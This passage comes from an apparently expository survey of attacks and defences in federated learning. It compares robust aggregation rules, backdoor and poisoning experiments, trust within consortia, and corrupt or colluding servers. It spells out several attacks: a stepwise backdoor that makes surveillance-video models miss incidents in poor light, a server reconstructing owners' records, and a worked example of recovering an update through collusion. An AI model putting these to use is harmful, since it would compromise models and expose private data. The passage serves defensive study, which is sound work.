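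They also designed an attack called mimic, in which every malicious owner copies the same honest owner. This gives that owner's data too much influence. Even if the server detected the copies, it couldn't identify the original owner. In this test, 5 of 25 owners were malicious and all digits were equally common. The table shows accuracy in both tests.

| Rule | No attack, similar owners | No attack, different owners | Mimic, similar owners | Mimic, different owners |
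|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 90.4% | 37.3% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 93.2% | 91.5% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. Centred clipping starts from a guess of the average, limits how far each update can lie from that guess, and then averages the limited updates.

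In the test without an attack, the models with less than 90% accuracy had learned only the two or three most common digits. Plain averaging did better than most robust rules in both tests, because it includes every honest owner's update and a copied honest update does it little harm, but it has no protection against other attacks. Centred clipping did well throughout, and Karimireddy and colleagues recommend it for practical use, but its proof covers at most 10% malicious owners and the server has to choose a suitable clipping limit.

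### Attacks within the normal spread

Malicious owners can also fabricate updates that look ordinary. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) introduced this approach with an attack that makes small changes to many parameters, either to disrupt training or to plant a backdoor. The attack evaded all the defences that existed at the time.

Small changes to each parameter are enough because a model has so many parameters. Suppose honest updates typically differ from their average by 1 in each of a million parameters. Each honest update is then about 1,000 away from the average. A malicious update that differs by 0.5 in every parameter is only 500 away, so a rule based on distance will select it over an honest one. When the server averages the updates, the honest deviations largely cancel, but the malicious ones add up because they all point the same way.

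Larger differences between honest owners make such attacks easier. *ProDiGy* (2025) gives this as the main reason defences that work on similar data become much weaker on uneven data.

The backdoor attacks by Fenaux and colleagues show how much room existing defences leave attackers. The researchers tested only seven of the 13 defences but expect similar results for the other six. Their attacker tried to stay just within what the defence would accept, and they counted an attack as successful if the backdoor worked more than half the time.

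The study also combined one of the seven defences, retraining on clean data after aggregation, with each of the other six. The table shows how many of the 20 owners had to be malicious for an attack on photographs (CIFAR-10) to succeed, with the backdoor's success rate in brackets. Where no attack succeeded, the rate is for eight malicious owners, the largest number tested.

| Defence | Alone | With retraining |
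|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (99.6%) | 1 (87.5%) |
| Norm-bounding | 1 (90.5%) | 4 (67.9%) |
| Krum | 1 (97.3%) | more than 8 (26.9%) |
| Median of group averages | 2 (99.8%) | 2 (84.7%) |
| The same, repeated with new groups | 2 (99.8%) | 2 (94.3%) |
| FLAME | 2 (55.6%) | more than 8 (13.7%) |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 (98.9%) | more than 8 (35.5%) |

FLAME groups updates by direction, limits their size and adds noise. Multi-Metrics combines three measures of distance and keeps the 30% of updates with the best scores.

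Fenaux and colleagues attribute the pattern to the size of the malicious change. Outlier-detection rules stop large changes, and retraining removes small ones. A combination works if no change is both too small for the rule to stop and too large for retraining to remove. The median of group averages lets such changes through because the attacker can shift every parameter slightly, and these shifts add up to a large change in the whole model.

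Three combinations withstood all the attacks, but a success rate of 35.5% is still serious if a single misclassified image can do harm. In the same study, published attacks that did not adapt to the defence mostly succeeded less than 4% of the time.

The owners in these tests had similar data. When Fenaux and colleagues divided the photographs unevenly, single defences gave mixed results. Multi-Metrics failed with two malicious owners instead of four, FLAME failed with four instead of two, and Krum still failed with one. The three successful combinations again withstood eight malicious owners, but their accuracy fell by about three to five percentage points, to between 70% and 74%.

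These results show that moderately uneven data need not weaken every defence. They are consistent with the formula for the breakdown point, which concerns overall error and the worst possible division of data. But they depend on having 2,000 clean images, slightly fewer than an average owner has, that represent all owners. If a server's clean data came only from the first hospital's young patients, retraining might erase some of what the model had learned about the elderly.

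### Grouping and momentum

Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, which makes the updates more alike before the server applies a robust rule:

1. The server randomly divides the owners into groups of s.
2. It averages the updates within each group.
3. It applies Krum, a median or another rule to the group averages.

A group with one hospital of each kind would report a threshold of 15, so the rule would no longer be limited to selecting either 10 or 20. In the mimic test on uneven data, groups of two raised accuracy from 37.3% to 53.2% for Krum, from 64.3% to 78.6% for the median, and from 78.9% to 91.2% for the geometric median.

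Averaging updates in groups of s, known as bucketing, reduces the variance of the honest inputs by a factor of s, but it can also multiply the malicious fraction by s. With 25 owners, five of them malicious, groups of two produce 13 averages, of which up to five (38%) contain a malicious update. Groups of three produce nine averages, and five contaminated averages would be a majority. Bucketing therefore requires the malicious fraction to be well below what the underlying rule tolerates.

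*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that random groups may put similar owners together, so bucketing can't guarantee any improvement in a particular round. The paper instead proposes nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of the m − t updates closest to it. In the paper's experiments, mixing consistently estimated the honest average more accurately than bucketing did. Both methods can bring a rule closer to the error floor, but not below it.

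Momentum reduces the random noise within each owner's updates, which leaves less room for attacks disguised as noise. Each owner sends a running average of its gradients instead of only the latest one, giving weight β to the previous average and 1 − β to the new gradient. With β = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten rounds.

But momentum can't remove lasting differences between hospitals with different patients, and Karimireddy and colleagues found that it wasn't enough by itself on uneven data. Momentum also requires owners to take part repeatedly. Ten hospitals can do this easily, but a phone that trains a model only once has no earlier gradients to average.

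### Models that fit every owner

The error floor disappears if one model can fit every honest owner's data. In the threshold example, the model could take the patient's age as an input and use a threshold of 10 for young adults and 20 for the elderly. The same model would then be best for both honest hospitals, so G would be zero.

Karimireddy and colleagues argue that large neural networks often come close to this situation because they have enough parameters to fit all the training data. They prove that training then reaches a point where the average honest gradient is zero, despite the malicious owners. Their proof requires B² < 1/(60c · t/m), where c is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. Even with c = 1, B² would have to be below 1/6 when 10% of owners are malicious, while the breakdown formula allows values up to 8. The condition may therefore be much stricter than necessary.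 A larger model can't help if two hospitals label identical scans differently.

Personalised models allow for such disagreements. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) split each model into two parts. All owners train a shared part that extracts features from the data, and each owner trains its own final layer, which turns those features into a prediction. The server applies a robust rule only to updates of the shared part. Each hospital could then keep its own alarm threshold.

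In theory, personalisation removes the part of the error that comes from differences between honest owners, and the remaining errors shrink with more data or more rounds. In experiments with 50 honest and five malicious owners per round, personalised models reached about 88% accuracy on photographs, compared with about 46% to 50% for a single shared model. On handwriting, personalisation raised accuracy from 70–73% to about 92%. The gain was smaller for predicting exam scores at different schools, where personalisation reduced the squared error by 3.5% to 17.7%.

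The photograph results probably exaggerate the protection against attacks. Each owner had only two kinds of picture and tested the model on its own data, so a personal final layer had a much easier task than a model for all ten kinds. The theory assumes that a suitable shared part exists, that training starts close to it and that the malicious fraction is small enough. It is not yet known whether the last assumption is necessary.

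### Reducing the differences themselves

*A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) deals with owners who differ mainly in how common each class is. Suppose 10% of one hospital's patients have a disease and 50% of another's do. Both could weight their examples as if the figure were 30%. If the disease looks the same in both hospitals, the difference between their gradients approaches zero as they collect more data. Malicious owners can still interfere when the owners choose the common weights, and they do the most damage by putting all their weight on the class to which honest owners give the least.

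B may be less of an obstacle when owners have plenty of data. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, September 2026) calculates the spread of honest gradients for regression instead of assuming fixed values of G and B. It finds that B² shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the number of new examples each owner uses per round, so with enough examples the breakdown point returns to one half.

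This result is consistent with the lower limit because it assumes that all honest owners' inputs have the same variances and correlations or, for nonlinear regression, the same distribution. The drug example violates this assumption, since only one hospital has patients who take the drug, and more patients of the same kind would not reduce B. The error from differences between the owners' true models also remains, however large τ is. So more data can bring the tolerable fraction of owners back to one half while the model remains inaccurate.

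The choice of starting model may also help. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) assumes a limit on the differences between honest gradients only at the start of training, whereas earlier work usually assumed one for every possible model. A finite limit always exists at a single point, but the guarantee gets worse as that limit grows. Owners could therefore benefit from starting with a public model on which their gradients already agree, although the assumption doesn't show how to find one.

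Privacy requirements can raise the error floor. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) considers owners who want to hide their entire contribution, not just single records. Even without malicious owners, the unavoidable error is then at least proportional to

d · G² · log(1/δ) / (ε²m²),

where d is the number of parameters, and smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. The number of examples per owner doesn't appear in the formula, because in the worst case an owner's examples are all copies of one another. Doubling the number of owners cuts this error to a quarter, which is easier for a phone service than for a group of ten hospitals.

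## Whether the bounds hold in consortia and among server operators

In a consortium of five organisations, one malicious member makes up 20% of the data owners, so the ceilings suggested for phone networks are not useful. A consortium has to either assume that all its members are honest (t = 0) or prepare for a much higher malicious fraction than a large phone service would expect.

Preparing for even one malicious member is difficult in a small group. The table applies three conditions from earlier sections to this case (t = 1). B² and the error rate must stay below the figures shown.

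| Members (m) | Malicious fraction | Krum's condition, 2t + 2 < m | Limit on B² (differences between honest owners) | Limit on the error rate of honest models in SafeNet's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | not met | 1 | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | not met | 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 20% | met | 3 | 37.5% |
| 10 | 10% | met | 8 | 44% |

As in the drug example, the limit on B² means that at least two honest members need data on each part of the problem.

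### How organisations come to trust one another

Consortia rely on their members to be honest, according to interviews by Kuo and colleagues. Between May and September 2025, they spoke to four people at organisations that own data, ten at providers of federated learning platforms and seven researchers. Eleven of the 21 worked on systems in production and the others on proofs of concept.

All 21 described projects that ran within established relationships and were governed by contracts. The contracts cover the training procedure, the data each member should supply, access to the model and penalties for violations. Kuo and colleagues point out that a contract doesn't block an attack. But it gives the other members a legal way to retaliate, which was enough for the projects to go ahead.

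Every deployment also had a single trusted coordinator, usually the member that led the consortium and sometimes the platform provider. The coordinator admitted members, arranged contracts, combined the updates and monitored the system. One interviewee in finance said that outside organisations wanted to deal only with the coordinator and not with one another. These consortia have N = 1 and assume T = 0 in the notation used here.

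Some interviewees were working on cryptographic protection, but others saw no need for it. A health care platform said the nature of its collaborations didn't require it. Two other platforms considered homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data, to require too much computation for training. An interviewee in finance expected people would eventually not want to trust a single party, and thought a blockchain could help where nobody wants a central party.

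Members want to benefit equally from the model, so consortia tend to form among organisations of similar size that contribute similar amounts of data. This also helps with security because a malicious member's share of the records is then close to its share of the owners, unlike in the earlier example where one organisation held half of all the records.

Penalties deter a member only if the others can detect an attack and prove who was responsible. If the penalty is $10 million but the chance of proving a violation is 1%, the expected penalty is $100,000. A contract also does little against an outsider who breaks into a member's computers. The interviews can't show how often either kind of attack happens, because they recorded what made people willing to cooperate, not how members behaved. They probably also missed organisations that distrusted their partners too much to start a project.

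### One malicious agency out of four

*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) tests what one dishonest member can achieve without the others noticing. Four simulated agencies train a model to recognise crimes and other incidents in surveillance video. One of them wants the model to overlook incidents in poor light.

The dataset has 1,900 real videos, half of which show incidents. The server keeps 380 as a test set, and the agencies divide the rest according to the types of incident each would normally encounter. The malicious agency is 25% of the owners but holds 38% of the training videos (582 of 1,520), the largest share of any agency.

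The attack works as follows:

1. The agency relabels its dark incident videos as normal and trains the current model on them together with its other videos.
2. It keeps only the changes to the parameters that training has moved least, between 5% and 25% of the total. Honest agencies are less likely to overwrite these later.
3. It enlarges the remaining changes by half and submits them.

The agency starts attacking in round 50 of 1,000 and stops after about 30 rounds, attacking either continuously or now and then. The server uses federated averaging or FedProx, a variant that discourages owners from moving far from the current model. The table shows averages over five versions of the attack, each run five times.

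| Aggregation | Attack | Drop in ordinary accuracy | Dark incidents missed, at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | occasional | 1.7% | 56.7% |
| Federated averaging | continuous | 7.5% | 77.1% |
| FedProx | occasional | 1.0% | 54.2% |
| FedProx | continuous | 4.2% | 72.6% |

Accuracy fluctuated by 2% to 3% per round even without an attack, so an operator would hardly notice the occasional version.

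Kaur and colleagues stress how long the backdoor lasted. With federated averaging and occasional attacks, the model missed at least 25% of dark incidents in an average of 336 rounds after the attack ended, though these rounds were not all consecutive. The miss rate was at least 50% in only two or three rounds and at least 40% in 13 to 19. A model without a backdoor also misses some incidents in the dark, so part of the 25% may be ordinary error.

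These results are compatible with Shejwalkar and colleagues' finding that untargeted attacks by an organisation's customers do almost no harm. Here the organisation itself is malicious, can submit any update, and wants to change the output for only one kind of video. Suppose dark incidents make up 4% of all videos and the model recognised all of them before the attack. If it then misses half of them, overall accuracy falls by two percentage points, which would count as a failure for an untargeted attack.

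The experiment doesn't show how a robust aggregation rule would perform. Krum's guarantee doesn't apply with four owners. A median would work in principle, but because each agency sees different incidents, the median might suppress the contribution of the only agency with data on a particular crime.

The server's own test videos may offer a better defence. Poor light occurs naturally, so clean test data should contain examples of this trigger. An operator who thought to measure accuracy separately for dark scenes might notice the attack. However, the attacker could instead choose indoor scenes or crowds, which the paper also proposes as triggers.

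### When one flaw compromises several owners

A consortium might estimate each member's risk of compromise and set t so that the number of compromised members is unlikely to exceed it. Suppose an attacker compromises each of ten owners with probability 5%. If these events are independent, the formula used earlier for malicious owners in a round gives about a 1.2% chance that three or more are compromised, so t = 2 would be enough about 99% of the time.

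However, the owners may all run the same supplier's software, in which case a single flaw can compromise all ten. The table compares three situations in which each owner's risk of compromise is about 5%.

| Source of the risk | Three or more compromised | Five or more compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for each owner independently | 1.2% | 0.006% |
| 4% for each owner independently, and 1% for a flaw in shared software | 1.6% | 1.0% |
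| 5% for a flaw in shared software, and no other risk | 5% | 5% |

In the first situation, a rule that tolerates four malicious owners instead of two reduces the chance of failure from 1.2% to 0.006%. In the second, the chance falls only from 1.6% to 1.0%, and a better aggregation rule can't reduce it further because the shared flaw compromises all ten owners at once.

These probabilities are illustrative, but shared software is common in the projects that Kuo and colleagues describe. Some platforms supply software libraries, and others also support hardware at the members' sites. One provider said that it handles contracts and deployment for several consortia, so a single break-in at that provider might affect more than one of them. Members keep some control, though, as another platform reported that some hospital IT departments refused to give it administrator access.

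A consortium could count suppliers as well as owners. If three suppliers serve four, three and three of the ten members, an attacker who compromises one supplier controls at most four members, still a minority. If the split is five, three and two, compromising one supplier could give the attacker half the members. But using different software for different members adds to the cost of projects already hampered by a lack of common standards.

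### The assumption that servers don't collude

Server operators can also collude. If two servers hold an owner's data as shares, either operator can recover the data once the other passes on its share. They can do this by e-mail, outside the protocol, without the owners ever knowing. Cryptography can't prevent this exchange, so a two-server system has to assume that T is at most 1.

Research papers give rather thin reasons for assuming that the two servers don't collude with each other. Qin, Yang and Tang (2025), in *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression*, adopt the assumption "following previous work", although they allow either server to collude with semi-honest owners. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* makes the same assumption, and suggests "a potential huge penalty if exposed" to keep servers from colluding with owners. That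 penalty could also apply to collusion between servers, but like a contract penalty in a consortium, it works only if somebody discovers the collusion.

Deployed systems rely on separate operators with reputations to lose. Firefox, for example, uses Prio to collect usage statistics rather than to train a model, but it makes the same assumption about its servers. The browser splits each measurement into two shares. According to Divvi Up, one share goes to Divvi Up's server and the other to a server run by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Divvi Up is a service of the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit behind the certificate authority Let's Encrypt.

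Mozilla says in *Built for Privacy* (2023) that it needed an independent and trustworthy partner, and it cites ISRG's excellent reputation. After development and testing, Mozilla engaged Divvi Up to process real data.

The company that wants the data often chooses the server operators who are supposed to protect the data from it. According to ISRG's *Introducing Prio Services*, ISRG runs one server and the customer has to find an operator for the second. The customer also splits and encrypts the data in its own apps and assembles the final result.

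Systems for public health have used the same division. *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* (Geoghegan, 2022) describes one that ISRG built in 2020 with Apple, Google, the MITRE Corporation and the US National Cancer Institute. Two organisations ran the servers, and the system gave health authorities statistics about Covid-19 exposure warnings on phones.

A second operator reduces several risks. Corrigan-Gibbs's *Privacy-preserving Firefox telemetry with Prio* lists theft, abuse by insiders and government snooping as dangers of collecting data in one place. With two operators, a thief has to break into both, and a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. But separate ownership doesn't guarantee that the operators fail independently, so the chance of both failing may not be the product of two small probabilities. Mozilla and ISRG are both based in the United States, so one government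 could try to compel both. If two operators installed the same open-source server software, one flaw could expose both shares.

### What one corrupt server can do

To save computation, many MPC training systems protect only against semi-honest servers. Some researchers defend this choice by arguing that cheating would visibly damage the model and that an established company wouldn't risk its reputation. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* challenges this argument with attacks that an operator would struggle to notice.

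As in the addition example, the honest servers can't detect a wrong number. A corrupt server can't read the data or the model, but it can add a number of its choice to the result of a multiplication. With enough of these errors, it can steer training. The attacker uses similar data of its own to plan the errors and doesn't need to know anything about the honest owners' records.

For simple linear models, the paper reports backdoors that worked almost 100% of the time and lowered accuracy by no more than about one percentage point. For small neural networks, backdoors worked at least 90% of the time and accuracy fell by up to four points. Operators usually check accuracy on test data, which would probably miss most of these attacks.

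A corrupt server can also make the finished model reveal more about individuals. The researchers tested whether an attacker could tell who was in the training data. On the Texas dataset, manipulation raised the share of people in the training data who were correctly identified from 3% to 76%, with one in 1,000 outsiders wrongly flagged. In another attack, they recovered nearly exact training images, but this reduced the model's accuracy to the level of random guessing, so an operator would notice.

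The number of corrupt servers stayed within T in these attacks, but the corrupt servers didn't behave as assumed. The tests simulated the protocol on unencrypted data and used small models, so they don't show how well the attacks would work on large models.

Protocols that are secure against malicious servers stop all the attacks, but training takes longer. A faster option is to protect only the step that turns the model's scores into probabilities, which took less than 1% of the computing time in one earlier system. This would prevent the attack that identifies people in the data, but not the backdoors. Spot checks on a small sample of multiplications could catch the backdoor attacks, some of which altered about 1.5 million results. But simple designs for these checks either save no time or let the attacker know in advance which results the others will check.

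Ordinary federated learning gives a corrupt server more power, because the server chooses the model that each owner trains and may see each owner's update. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a server that sends an owner models altered to separate the contributions of individual records to the update, so that the server can recover the records from the update.

In one test, an owner had 2,048 records from a census dataset on income. The server recovered all of them in 11 rounds and confirmed in the next round that they were correct. An earlier method needed 20 rounds, even with knowledge about the data that a real attacker wouldn't have. In the early rounds it also mixed false records with true ones, and the attacker couldn't tell which were which.

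The attack depends on owners training whatever model they receive without checking it. The main experiments used a fairly simple network and a single training step per round on all of the owner's data. Diana and colleagues say that nobody has systematically tested the attack against privacy protections. Owners could detect an altered model if the server had to prove that each model was the correct result of the agreed aggregation rule, as in Lesaignoux and colleagues' system.

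The result is still worrying for the consortia in the interviews, which trust a single coordinator and sometimes use no cryptographic protection. One interviewee described datasets of dozens to low hundreds of records per institution, far fewer than the server recovered in this test.

### Collusion between owners and servers

A corrupt server can make a small number of malicious owners much more effective. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* tested a targeted attack in which owners contributed a few mislabelled examples and a server amplified their effect on training. With a linear model on the Texas data, the success rate rose from 8% to 100% and accuracy stayed at 60%. The attack was easier to notice with a neural network on shopping records, where the success rate rose from 36% to 90% but accuracy fell from 54% to 41%.

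A value of t that is safe with honest servers may be unsafe when one server is malicious. Chaudhari and colleagues' threat model allows poisoned owners and corrupt servers to work together, but its guarantee depends on a protocol that withstands whatever the corrupt servers do.

Collusion can also expose an honest owner's update. In *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning*, one server learns the distances between updates so that it can run a rule such as Krum. Suppose an honest update is (3, 4), and three owners colluding with that server submit (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The server learns that their squared distances from the honest update are 25, 20 and 18. It can then call the unknown update (x, y) and solve 25 − 20 = 2x − 1 and 25 − 18 = 2y − 1 to get x = 3 and y = 4.

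To recover a whole update this way, the server needs one more colluding owner than the model has parameters, which is over a million owners for the network tested in the paper. But a few colluding owners are enough to reveal how far the update goes in directions they choose. The paper is inconsistent about this threat, since one passage allows the servers to collude with malicious owners and another assumes the servers have no incentive to.

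An insider at a software company may not need accomplices. Mozilla writes the browser that splits Firefox users' data and also runs one of the two servers. Someone who could secretly change the browser could make it send Mozilla a second, unsplit copy of each measurement, while Divvi Up, which runs the other server, would still receive a normal-looking share. The second server doesn't protect against this attack, but outsiders can inspect Firefox's source code, which makes the attack risky.

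The same problem can arise in a consortium if the platform provider supplies every member's software and also acts as coordinator. An attacker who takes over the provider then controls all m owners and the only server, so the bounds on malicious owners and malicious servers, though stated separately, both depend on the same company.

The table shows which guarantee fails first when an assumption breaks. The first four rows concern the outsourced setting with several servers.

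| What goes wrong | What fails first | What can still hold |
|---|---|---|
| More than t owners are malicious | accuracy, often on the attacker's chosen inputs before overall | privacy during training and correct computation |
| More than T servers pool their shares but otherwise follow the protocol | privacy | correct computation and accuracy |
| At most T servers are corrupt, but they deviate from a protocol designed for semi-honest ones | correct computation, which can lead to backdoors and leaks | ordinary accuracy, but without a guarantee |
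| More than T servers are malicious | privacy and correct computation together | nothing is certain |
| The only server in ordinary federated learning is malicious | privacy of the owners' records, and control over the model | nothing is certain |
| An insider controls the owners' software and a server | privacy, before the software has split the data | nothing is certain |

A third or fourth server wouldn't help against the insider, because the data can leak before they reach any server.
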